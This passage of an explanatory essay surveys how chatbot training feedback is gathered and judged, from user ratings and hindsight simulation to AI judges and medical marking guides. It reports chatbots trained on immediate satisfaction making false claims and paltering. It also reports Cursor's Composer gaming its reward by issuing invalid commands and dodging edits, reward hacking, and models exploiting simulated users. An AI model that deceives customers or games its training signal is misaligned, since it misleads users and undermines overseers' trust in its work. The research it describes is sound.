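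Those differences weaken every comparison between the pools. LMArena's users also aren't typical, since many are there to test models and won't act on the answers.

### Who clicks at all

Most users never rate anything. Developers rarely publish the proportion who do, but *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes user feedback as sparse and occasionally adversarial. The missing ratings matter mainly because the people who rate aren't a random sample of users. They choose when to rate, and the answer they get affects that choice.

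Suppose 10,000 people get a warm answer, 10,000 get a careful one, and each answer satisfies 80% of its readers. Warmth makes satisfied readers more likely to click, so 2% of them give the warm answer a thumbs-up, compared with 1% for the careful answer. Among dissatisfied readers, 2% give a thumbs-down in both cases. The warm answer gets 160 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, so 80% of its ratings are positive. The careful answer gets 80 and 40, so 67% are positive. A developer looking at these ratings would conclude that the warm answer is better, although both satisfied the same number of people, and collecting more ratings wouldn't correct the error.

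The mix of people who click may also change over time. Anthropic found that risky conversations became more common in its rated data during 2025, but couldn't tell why. One explanation Sharma, McCain and colleagues consider is that better models make fewer plain mistakes. If fewer people click to complain about broken code, emotional conversations will make up a larger share of the rated conversations, even if they are no more common overall.

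### Learning from what users write and do next

Developers can also learn from users who never click the rating buttons. Users give feedback when they reply that the answer ignored half of the question, or when they copy the suggested code into a program.

Some of these signals work well. Cursor, a coding tool, suggests code as people type, and they can accept or ignore each suggestion. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the company explains how it trains the model on these reactions. In a simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and staying silent earns nothing. If p is the probability that the user will accept, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

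0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to speak only when it has more than a 25% chance of being useful. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 28% more often. A programmer can usually judge a short piece of code on the spot and gets no flattery from it, which removes two of the main problems with thumbs-up data. Accepted code can still contain a mistake that nobody notices until later.

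Emotional reactions are harder to use safely. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get a "Love" reaction, then combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, Love reactions rose by 28%. The team also reports reward hacking, in which a model increases its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They had to balance the objectives carefully.

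A follow-up message contains more information than a click, and can reveal something that every candidate answer lacked. If neither answer asked about the tablet, the daughter might write back that he takes three kinds and she isn't sure which one to skip, and a developer could use her message to write a better first answer. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used follow-ups from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, to rewrite unsatisfactory answers, and trained the model to prefer the new versions. They also trained models with rewards based on each user's history. Both methods beat strong baselines at following instructions and adapting to the user.

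Other results are less encouraging. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that using the content of users' follow-up messages improved a model's answers to short, human-designed questions but not to longer, more complex ones. The feedback was also less useful when the user's original prompt was poor.

Follow-ups can encourage sycophancy too. If the daughter replies that she only wanted to know whether he could skip the tablet, a model trained to avoid such complaints may stop asking which tablet it is. Before training on her message, the developer needs to work out whether the model misunderstood her or she is objecting to something she needed to hear.

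A safer option is to learn only certain things from users. Movva and colleagues tested this on paid raters for Community Alignment, though it could also work for users. The raters differed most in whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning this preference from up to 16 of a person's conversations improved predictions of their other choices by up to 1.1% on a standard measure. The gain is small, but a model that learns only a person's layout preferences can't use them to confirm that person's political views or suspicions about other people.

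### How much of the distance disappears

If the daughter rates the answer right after reading it, the gap in knowledge of her situation almost disappears. But she still lacks a pharmacist's knowledge and can't see whether the chatbot opened the leaflet it mentioned. Her thumbs-up is good evidence that the answer was clear and relevant, but much weaker evidence that it was safe.

Collecting feedback from users narrows the gap in social group between raters and users only to the extent that the users who click a rating resemble those who don't. The conditions they rate under are different from those of paid raters, but only partly better. A user has no queue of tasks and nobody will dismiss her for being slow, but nobody pays her to check a claim, and she may click within seconds.

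A user has a stake in the answer that no bonus can give a paid rater. That stake gives her reason to care whether the advice is right, but also to hope it's the advice she wanted. Her concern for accuracy probably affects her rating more when a mistake is obvious at once, as with broken code, but her hope has more influence when the mistake would take a week to show.

Like a paid rater, she judges the response before she knows what happened as a result. To find out, the developer would have to ask her again later, which is called hindsight feedback. Her father still has no influence on the feedback unless she considers him when she gives it.

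Coyne's advice to use separate raters for separate qualities applies here. Users could report whether the model understood them, whether the code ran and how they like their answers laid out. Raters who have nothing to gain from the answer could judge whether it flattered the user or was harmful to others, if the developer asks them to and gives them time to check. When the two groups disagree about an answer, OpenAI's experience suggests that the developer shouldn't defer to the users' thumbs-up ratings.

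## Can feedback wait until the consequences are known?

The daughter might rate the chatbot's answer differently a week after reading it, because she would know by then whether her father had fallen. A developer can collect this hindsight feedback by waiting and asking her again, or by showing a rater a simulation of what happens next.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a simulation method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. They argue that the value of advice depends on what happens when someone acts on it, whereas a rating at the end of a chat reflects what the person expects to happen. A chatbot can earn a high rating by giving good advice or by making the person too optimistic, and training rewards both.

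### Choosing an 8K television

In the main experiment, a customer asks a shop's chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see a table of their features. In one case, the customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one.

| Option | Price | Resolution in the chatbot's table |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified |
| C | $1,438 | 8K |

A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B was the cheapest option with 8K, and the customer bought it. One trained on hindsight feedback recommended C.

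The hindsight training has five steps:

1. A simulated customer has a conversation with each of two shops' chatbots.
2. After each conversation, the customer buys one of the products or leaves with nothing.
3. A language model acting as a "world model" simulates the result, such as a television that turns out not to have 8K.
4. A judge playing the customer, who now knows the results, picks the more satisfactory service.
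5. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices, using DPO or a reward model with reinforcement learning.

The version with immediate feedback leaves out the third step. The researchers measured how well customers really did with a separate score, which they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. If B lacks 8K, buying C scores 1, buying A scores 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77, and buying B scores −1.

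### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways to value a conversation. Both average the utility over the possible states of the world, but they take the probabilities from different places:

foresight value = Σ (probability the customer gives to each state) × (utility in that state)

hindsight value = Σ (probability the world model gives to each state) × (utility in that state)

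The chatbot's words can change the customer's probabilities, but they can't change the world model's if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The chatbot can still affect hindsight value by changing what the customer buys, as good advice should.

Suppose there is an even chance that B has 8K. If it does, buying B scores 1 and buying C scores 0.70, because the customer paid more than necessary. If it doesn't, buying B scores −1 and buying C scores 1.

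| What the chatbot tells the customer | Purchase | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B has 8K | B | 1 | 0 |
| B might have 8K, and C definitely does | C | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The false claim gets better feedback immediately, but the honest answer gets better feedback in hindsight. Under this rule, the customer should buy B only if she is at least 87% sure it has 8K, and the false claim makes her certain.

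The researchers also prove a result about how far ahead a rater needs to see. They assume that each step into the future counts γ (gamma) times as much as the step before, where γ is less than 1. If the rater sees N steps beyond the conversation, the part she doesn't see can change the comparison between two answers by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If each step is a day and γ is 0.9, a rater who sees only the first day could miss up to 90% of the largest possible difference between two answers. If she sees three weeks, she could miss at most 11%. But the proof doesn't guarantee that a simulated future is accurate.

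### The results

All the training feedback came from a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, rather than from people. It acted as the customer, the world model and the judge, and produced 10,000 training comparisons for each task. The chatbots were smaller Llama models. The table shows the results for one of them, with ratings from simulated customers on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Average rating | Average true utility |
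|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but would have done better to buy nothing. Hindsight feedback raised true utility above zero, to a still modest 0.18. A perfect score wasn't always possible because some shops had no suitable product. The pattern was similar for chatbots recommending restaurants and online courses. Hindsight training on shopping alone also raised a model's average score on a general hallucination test from 0.44 to 0.50, while standard training lowered it to 0.43.

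The team then recruited 200 people, each of whom shopped for one product. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. They rated the chatbot, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirement, and then rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used that choice to measure regret.

| | Standard training | Hindsight training |
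|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings are a poor guide here. The difference of 0.05 in the first row could easily be chance, so people's first impressions didn't distinguish a chatbot that often misled them from a much more honest one. The differences in the other rows are far too large to be chance.

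These shoppers weren't spending their own money, though. The researchers gave them a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and the shoppers chose from preset questions with prewritten replies. The session took about five minutes, so the study provides good evidence about discovering a false claim but little evidence about living with a bad purchase.

To check the AI judge, the team asked 30 people to judge each of ten cases. The AI agreed with the majority on all ten, but a judge that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still do that in about one of every 20 such tests.

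A more basic problem is that all the tasks had a known right answer. Hindsight mostly revealed facts that were already in the chatbot's table. A rater who could look up the television's resolution would have caught the false claim without a simulation. The experiments clearly show that raters need the facts, but they are weaker evidence that simulating the future helps when there is nothing to look up.

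### Claims that don't depend on the truth

But a fact-checker wouldn't catch everything. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied how immediate feedback had affected the chatbots' honesty. The paper takes the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to the truth.

In another test using the shop, the researchers controlled what the chatbot's table showed about the cheapest product. When the table showed that the product lacked a feature the customer wanted, the original model claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time. After training on immediate satisfaction, the model did so 67.9% of the time. When the table didn't show whether the product had the feature, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5% after training.

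The chatbot might have become worse at reading the table, or it might have stopped reporting what it read. To find out, the team asked it multiple-choice questions and used the probability it gave to each answer as a measure of its "belief". They then calculated

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims|

The index is near 1 when the model's claims have little to do with its beliefs and near 0 when the two are closely linked, even if the model consistently lies. Training raised the index by about 0.29, which suggests that the chatbot could still read the table but relied on it less when talking to customers.

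The most harmful behavior was paltering, or misleading people with true statements. For example, a chatbot might mention an investment fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risk. After controlling for other kinds of misleading language, paltering was associated with a loss in true utility of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after. Paltering supports the case for hindsight better than the television example does, because a rater checking each sentence might approve the statement about the fund, but a rater who saw the investor lose money would have a reason to object.

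The follow-up reuses the standard-trained models from the first paper, so it isn't an independent replication. It also compares models before and after standard training, which makes it better evidence that this training makes models more misleading than that delaying feedback helps. All four kinds of misleading language that the team measured became more common after training, by 27–58% in the shop but by only about 4–10% on two broader sets of questions.

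### When the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate world model does limited damage because the chatbot can't bias its predictions toward good outcomes. To test this, they replaced the large world model with the small model they were training. With reinforcement learning, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, far better than the −0.71 with immediate feedback.

This is reassuring about random errors. If a simulator reports the wrong result 20% of the time, a purchase worth 1 looks worth 0.6 on average and one worth −1 looks worth −0.6, so the better purchase still scores higher. But if the simulator and the chatbot have both learned from the same text that people can safely skip blood pressure tablets, the simulator will show the father feeling fine every time. Hindsight feedback will then favour the breezy answer without the chatbot having to persuade anyone.

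Keeping the conversation out of the simulator's input is also harder when the user isn't shopping. To simulate the father's week, the simulator needs information about what his daughter did, and perhaps about what the chatbot told her to watch for. If the input includes a confident statement that the tablet is harmless, the simulator may generate a week in which the tablet does no harm. A developer could provide only the daughter's actions and the medical facts, but would have to know those facts first.

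A model can also learn to exploit a simulator's quirks. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users may agree with a model's errors, so that the model learns to win the simulator's approval instead of completing the task. Using several simulators may not solve this. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains agents with simulated users, cautions that simulators from different model families may share biases. It also leaves open whether its results hold for real people.

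Even an accurate simulation can leave out something important. In one failure that Liang and colleagues describe, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A was $950 and B was $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said only A was suitable, and the customer bought it. The customer would have learned that A had adjustable racks, but not that B also had them for $180 less. Real outcomes have the same limitation, because people rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

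### Slow, widespread and disputed consequences

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture a process with many stages. It might take ten years to find out whether somebody should have left a secure job to start a business, and the answer depends on things like interest rates and the person's health. A simulator can produce a plausible story about those years, but a rater would mostly be judging the story.

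Feedback can underweight rare harms even when they happen quickly. Suppose the breezy answer leads to someone falling in 10% of families and satisfies the rest. The careful answer leads to someone falling in 1%, annoys 15% who have to ring the pharmacist, and satisfies 84%. If people report only whether they were satisfied, the breezy answer scores higher, 90% to 84%, even after everyone knows what happened. The feedback has to record how bad each outcome was as well as how often it occurred.

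Even delayed feedback may leave out consequences for other people. If a landlord uses a model's letter to threaten a tenant with legal action and the tenant leaves, the landlord will probably rate the letter even more highly in hindsight. A rater would also have to see what happened to the tenant to take those consequences into account.

Sometimes people agree about what happened but disagree about whether it was good. A woman who leaves her husband on a chatbot's advice may think it was the best decision of her life, while her children think it was a disaster. Waiting can't settle this, so the developer still has to decide whose judgement should count.

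People may also never discover that the advice was wrong. Claude users who had apparently acted on a false belief still gave above-average ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users periodically, and that developers could train on long-term outcomes. A check-in could help somebody who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote, but it would do little for somebody who still believes that their neighbours are spying on them.

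### Waiting for real outcomes

Real outcomes avoid a simulator's errors, but each kind has its own costs.

| Outcome | Typical delay | Crediting one answer | Privacy cost | How a model could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up survey | Days to weeks | Hard, because much else happens in between | The developer must link the person to the chat | Persuade people that things went well |
| Returned purchase | Days to weeks | Easier, but people also return things for unrelated reasons | Low for a shop that already has the records | Discourage returns |
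| Learning gains | Weeks to months | Hard, because teachers and homework matter too | Test scores, often children's | Teach only what the test covers |
| Health measures | Days to years | Very hard, because illnesses change on their own | Medical records | Steer sicker people away |

Asking about outcomes can also intrude on the privacy of somebody who never used the chatbot. To learn how the advice about the tablets turned out, the developer would have to ask the daughter about her father's health.

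A trial by the UK's AI Security Institute illustrates the problem of credit. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. About 95% answered a follow-up survey two to three weeks later. About 75% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but they were no better off than the control group by then.

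Without the control group, a developer might have credited or blamed the advice for changes that would have happened anyway. Even the reports of following advice are hard to interpret, since about 60% of the people who had chatted about hobbies said they had followed advice too. An ordinary chatbot company would also struggle to get 95% of its users to answer a survey.

The effect of a single conversation on well-being is probably too small to measure for each answer. Suppose two versions of a model differ by 0.05 standard deviations in their effect on well-being. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need follow-ups from about 6,300 people per version. A company with hundreds of millions of users could do this to compare two versions, but not for every answer. Follow-up surveys are therefore more useful for choosing between models than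 for training one answer at a time.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose a similar order in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*. Developers would first use opt-in follow-up surveys to evaluate models, and would train on the responses only after validating the surveys. They accept that such measures are noisy and could encourage surveillance. But they reply that companies already optimise for engagement, which can also affect people's lives and gets less scrutiny. Making the surveys optional protects privacy, though the users who opt in may differ from those who don't.

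They also suggest training a model to predict a conversation's outcome from its opening turns. Suppose the predicted chance of a good outcome starts at 40%, rises to 60% after the first answer and falls to 50% after the second. The first answer scores 0.2 and the second scores -0.1. If the outcome is good, the last step adds 0.5. The total is 0.6, which is the real outcome (1) minus the first prediction (0.4). Poor predictions can credit the wrong turn, but they can't change which conversations score best overall, as long as the developer eventually observes the real outcome.

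Researchers who train AI agents face the same problem within a single task. As *AHEAD* (2026) explains, a reward for success doesn't show which of an agent's decisions were responsible. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the language model to judge, after a successful result, which steps helped. *From Topology to Trajectory* (2026) describes a supply-chain agent whose earlier decisions get new scores when later effects appear, such as tariffs on a contract that had looked cheap. These methods extend hindsight to the steps within a task, but the papers don't test whether it improves advice to people.

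### What companies already train on

Some companies do train models on what happens after an answer, though usually soon after. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its autocomplete model and collect data on how people respond. It now uses a similar method for Composer, its model for larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users typically respond within an hour and that Cursor can release an improved version every five hours. In a live test, the model's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

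Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor caught both problems and changed the reward. The daughter needed a clarifying question, but a model can also ask one to avoid being judged.

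Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with because they are trying to get something done. This is plausible for code, which often fails visibly. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, since people will be judging a finished result.

In advertising, the outcome that matters most is often too rare to train on. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to write ads using records of which versions people had clicked. They fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model by comparing past ads that differed only in their text, and they penalised long ads. In a ten-week test with about 35,000 advertisers, the new model raised the proportion of views that led to a click by 6.7%.

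Advertisers mainly want sales, but purchases were too rare and noisy, so the team used clicks. If 3% of views led to a click and 0.1% to a purchase, detecting a 6.7% improvement would take about 117,000 views of each version using clicks and about 3.6 million using purchases. Clicks show what works for the advertiser, who is the user here. The people reading the ads are affected third parties, and a click doesn't show whether they were glad they bought the product.

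Developers can also credit a later signal to the wrong answer. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes models that predict whether a chatbot user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. People often left an early clarifying question unrated and then approved the final answer, so the thumbs-up model learned to prefer wordy answers over clarifying questions. People also tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery and pleasantries are common. Meta's team used these predictions only as additional scores when selecting among answers, not directly as a reward for reinforcement learning.

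Recommender systems, which choose videos or posts for people, ran into similar problems earlier. YouTube relied heavily on clicks until 2012, when it began using viewing time because a click didn't show whether anyone had watched the video. It later added surveys asking viewers whether a video had been worth their time, and trained a model to predict how other viewers would answer. Each measure came closer to what viewers valued, but the last one is again a prediction, and it depends on who answers the surveys.

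### Should a model be trained on outcomes at all?

If a model can influence the outcome measure, waiting longer gives it more opportunities to do so. A shopping assistant trained to reduce returns might recommend better televisions, but it might also use several conversations to persuade a customer that a 4K television is good enough, or make the returns policy sound complicated.

For this reason, *MONA* (2025) proposes nearly the opposite of hindsight feedback. It trains an agent on the immediate reward for each step plus an overseer's estimate of how much that step improves the future. Later results don't affect the score, so training doesn't reward the agent for learning a long strategy that the overseer can't follow. The agent might still fool the overseer about a single step, but the researchers consider that problem easier to address.

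Liang and colleagues distrust forecasts because a chatbot can influence them, while MONA relies on forecasts to limit what a model can gain by manipulating later events. The better choice depends on whether the forecast or the later outcome is easier to manipulate. A chatbot can easily mislead a customer about a television's resolution but can't change the resolution. The outcome may be easier to manipulate when it is a well-being survey, because a chatbot that talks to somebody every day could influence their answers but would find it harder to influence the forecast of a psychologist who never speaks to it.

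A developer could also use real outcomes to improve the forecasts. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trained language models to predict events such as elections and court decisions, then scored them on what happened. This made their predictions more accurate and their stated probabilities more reliable. The models couldn't affect the events, so they could score well only by predicting them correctly. A similar forecaster, trained on records of what happened to patients who stopped various blood pressure tablets, could help a rater judge the answer to the daughter before anyone skips a dose. But those patients may have stopped on a doctor's advice, so the forecaster could underestimate the danger to a man who stops on a chatbot's advice.

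## What changes when AI judges and expert marking guides replace raters?

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. Developers instruct it with a constitution, which sets out general principles for a model's behaviour, or a marking guide, which lists the criteria for one question. They then no longer need a paid rater for every comparison. But people still write the criteria, the judge learned from other people's text and ratings, and somebody has to check its scores. Any of these people can still be distant from the model's users.

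### From constitutions to marking guides

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced the best-known early method for replacing raters with an AI judge. The company's researchers wrote 16 principles, though members of the public have since drafted such principles too. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers to harmful requests using these principles, and the researchers trained it to imitate the rewrites. Then a model acting as judge read pairs of answers, each pair with a randomly chosen principle, and gave a probability that each answer was the better one. The researchers trained a reward model on those probabilities. If the judge gave 80% to the careful answer about the blood pressure tablets, the Bradley-Terry formula would score that answer log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points, higher than the other. People still compared answers for helpfulness, so AI feedback replaced human comparisons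 only for harmlessness.

An early comparison by Google researchers, *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), found that AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback for summarising text. People preferred summaries from the model trained with AI feedback to those from a model trained with neither 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained with human feedback. These people were also raters, so the result shows that an AI could imitate raters on this task, but not that its feedback reflected what readers needed from a summary.

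By 2026 developers were using written criteria much more widely. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that January, it said Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes a model that judges its own answers against written criteria on tasks without an automatic check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of marking guides, covers their use both on such tasks and alongside automatic checks. In one project it describes, rewarding models using marking guides and automatic checks together worked better than using either alone.

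### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well models handle 5,000 conversations about health. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to an open-source version. The physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in all, and each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. In two examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a response earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose.

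An AI judge, originally GPT-4.1, takes one criterion at a time and decides whether the answer meets it. As Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) explain in *JHealthBench-L*, the score is then

points for all the criteria met / total of the positive points available

Here is an invented guide for the daughter's question.

| Criterion | Points | Breezy answer | Careful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which tablet he takes | +8 | Not met | Met |
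| Advises calling a pharmacist or doctor first | +7 | Not met | Met |
| Explains that dizziness is a common side effect | +4 | Met | Not met |
| Is warm and easy to read | +3 | Met | Not met |
| Says skipping doses should be fine without knowing the tablet | −9 | Met | Not met |
| Score | | −2/22 = −0.09 | 15/22 = 0.68 |

The rater in the original example picked the breezy answer. Under this guide, the other answer scores higher, but only because someone thought to include the first and last criteria. Without them, both answers would score 7/14.

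Unlike a rater's comparison, a guide can also include points for something that none of the candidate answers contains. A physician writing the guide could give five points to an answer that suggests the family measure the father's blood pressure while he is standing.

HealthBench is a test, but a developer can also use the same kind of score as the reward in training, instead of a score from a reward model. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, the 0.77 gap in the table would multiply the odds of the careful answer over the breezy one by more than 2,000. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right, is a special case of this reward with only one criterion.

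### How well do the judge and the physicians agree?

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's verdicts against 60,896 physician verdicts. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on a random sample of 3,000 of these examples, using a score that weights met and unmet criteria equally and equals 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.681 against one another.

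However, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians' verdicts in this check covered only 34 widely shared criteria, not the benchmark's tens of thousands of criteria written for particular conversations.

An AI judge's agreement with clinicians also doesn't show that it is accurate, as Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*. HealthBench's only ground truth is clinicians' opinions, and 91.2% of the verdicts come from examples that only two clinicians judged. The agreement Kaul and Khurshid found on 5,105 examples about whether an answer was factually accurate is consistent with GPT-4.1 being right every time and the clinicians 79% of the time, but also with GPT-4.1 being right 66% of the time and the clinicians 88%.

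By their counts, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict as a clinician 79% of the time, while two clinicians agreed 75% of the time. But when one clinician found an answer inaccurate, the other clinician agreed in 42% of cases and GPT-4.1 in only 29%. GPT-4.1's overall agreement was high partly because it, like the clinicians, passed most answers. For a training reward, missed errors matter more than average agreement, because optimisation favours whatever the judge passes.

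Physicians split on 22.5% of HealthBench cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of a split were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, which a real patient could have clarified. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

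Results for other medical judges vary with the task. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an automated grader scored 0.930 against the majority of three physicians, while individual physicians averaged 0.904 against a reference based on their peers. In *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025), automated measures using reference answers written by clinicians produced rankings of 28 AI systems that closely matched those from human ratings. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which more than 400 physicians' ratings of real cases differed substantially from AI judges' ratings. It also cites one in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. A developer would need to check a judge separately for each kind of criterion.

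The result also depends on which doctors do the checking. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, compared its judge with two groups of doctors, one mostly residents, who are still in training, and the other mostly more senior physicians. The groups agreed substantially but not uniformly. Disputed answers were often plausible but did not spell out things like emergency thresholds or limits on medication. A model trained with a judge tuned to the more lenient group would learn that it can leave out such warnings.

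### What nobody asked the patients

Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI produced the benchmark's conversations with synthetic generation and with people trying to find the models' weaknesses, so they don't draw on any patient's experience. Physicians decided what a good answer contained and how many points each part was worth. Patients weren't asked whether they understood an answer or could afford to follow it, or how they would weigh a warm tone against a missing caveat. HealthBench also has no data on outcomes, because nobody followed the advice.

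Patients might well have chosen different criteria. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026) studied how patients and physicians see AI advice on type 2 diabetes. Patients compared the advice with having no information and tended to trust answers that seemed helpful and responsive, while physicians compared it with adequate clinical care and looked for omitted warnings. Many patients also wanted advice that accounted for their other illnesses and the constraints on their lives. The two groups didn't rate the same answers, so the study can't show how often they would disagree.

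Patients still shouldn't overrule physicians about warfarin, because a patient who likes an answer may have missed a dangerous omission, as users who rate flattering answers highly often do. But physicians can't report a patient's priorities from their own knowledge, and a single score combines medical judgement with judgement about those priorities.

Doctors may also draw on a narrower kind of expertise when they write criteria than when they treat people. Kaul and Khurshid estimate that about 86% of the clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark for clinicians' questions, come directly from a guideline or similar document. In practice, doctors follow guidelines only about 55–60% of the time. Some of these departures reflect mistakes or outdated training. But Kaul and Khurshid also cite research suggesting that doctors follow guidelines less closely when they treat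 their own families. If so, a doctor with a stake in the outcome may give advice that differs from the criteria she would write for a stranger.

Criteria also reflect assumptions from the writer's country. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their criteria for Japan, using a language model to write drafts and physicians to revise them. They changed details such as emergency numbers, available medicines and the thresholds for high blood pressure. In one case, if they had replaced the name of a cough syrup without rewriting the criterion, it would have penalised a true statement about the Japanese product's ingredients.

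Compared with a plain translation, the adapted version reversed 17.7% of verdicts on the modified criteria, while regrading alone changed 7.3%. The two versions still ranked 18 models similarly (a correlation of 0.817), so a company could have used the translation to choose between models without much trouble. But training a Japanese chatbot on it would have rewarded some advice that was wrong for Japan.

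### Errors that no criterion covers

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an answer contains a mistake that the marking guide's writers didn't anticipate. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 model, had another model insert one clinical error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed danger for a particular patient, and scored both versions under the same guide. Clinical reviewers assessed a sample of 117 pairs, and about 80% of their verdicts were that the error could change a diagnosis or treatment.

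The most common result was a tie. Counting each tie as half, the original answer scored higher under HealthBench's guides 59.9% of the time, where 50% would be no better than chance. The original won a majority of comparisons for only three of 13 types of error. In one example, multiplying a safe dose by 100 left the score indistinguishable from the original's.

The errors were planted, and real ones might be easier or harder to catch. The original answers might also have contained mistakes. Still, the reason for the ties is fairly clear. Criteria worked best when they named the specific fact the error altered. A physician can foresee that a model might tell somebody with chest pain to wait, but she can't list every wrong dose it might give.

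Farrow and colleagues also tried checking the claims in tied answers against web search results. The check flagged about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified the originals. Using such a checker as a reward might teach a model to avoid claims that are hard to look up.

Training could make these gaps worse, because a model learns to write whatever earns points under the guide. About 39% of HealthBench's criteria concern completeness, according to Inspect Evals, and about 70% of the criteria in Agnoli and colleagues' sample add points rather than subtract them. Extra content can therefore raise a score even if it includes a mistake that no criterion covers. Farrow and colleagues cite research in which training on marking guides made answers more complete but less accurate.

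### Guides for other professions

Contractors hired for their professional knowledge now write similar guides for law, finance and consulting. Mercor's *AI Productivity Index* (2025) describes how the company recruits experienced professionals, who write tasks based on their own work and list criteria for a good result. An AI judge then applies those criteria. Katya's first project for Mercor followed much the same pattern.

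A marking guide written by a professional can overlook people the profession doesn't serve. A lawyer writing criteria for the landlord's letter might award points for citing the correct notice period and using a firm tone. She might also subtract eight points for threatening legal action that the landlord can't take. If she leaves out that penalty, the guide doesn't protect the tenant, and the AI judge may reward the threat for its firmness.

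But a marking guide makes this omission easier to find than an ordinary comparison does. A housing charity could read the criteria and notice that none mentions the tenant. If a rater had only picked one letter over another, the charity would have to guess why.

### Can an AI judge stand in for an absent user?

If the raters don't resemble the users, a developer might tell an AI judge to answer as, say, a Black woman with a college degree. Three studies from 2026 suggest this is an unreliable way to represent people.

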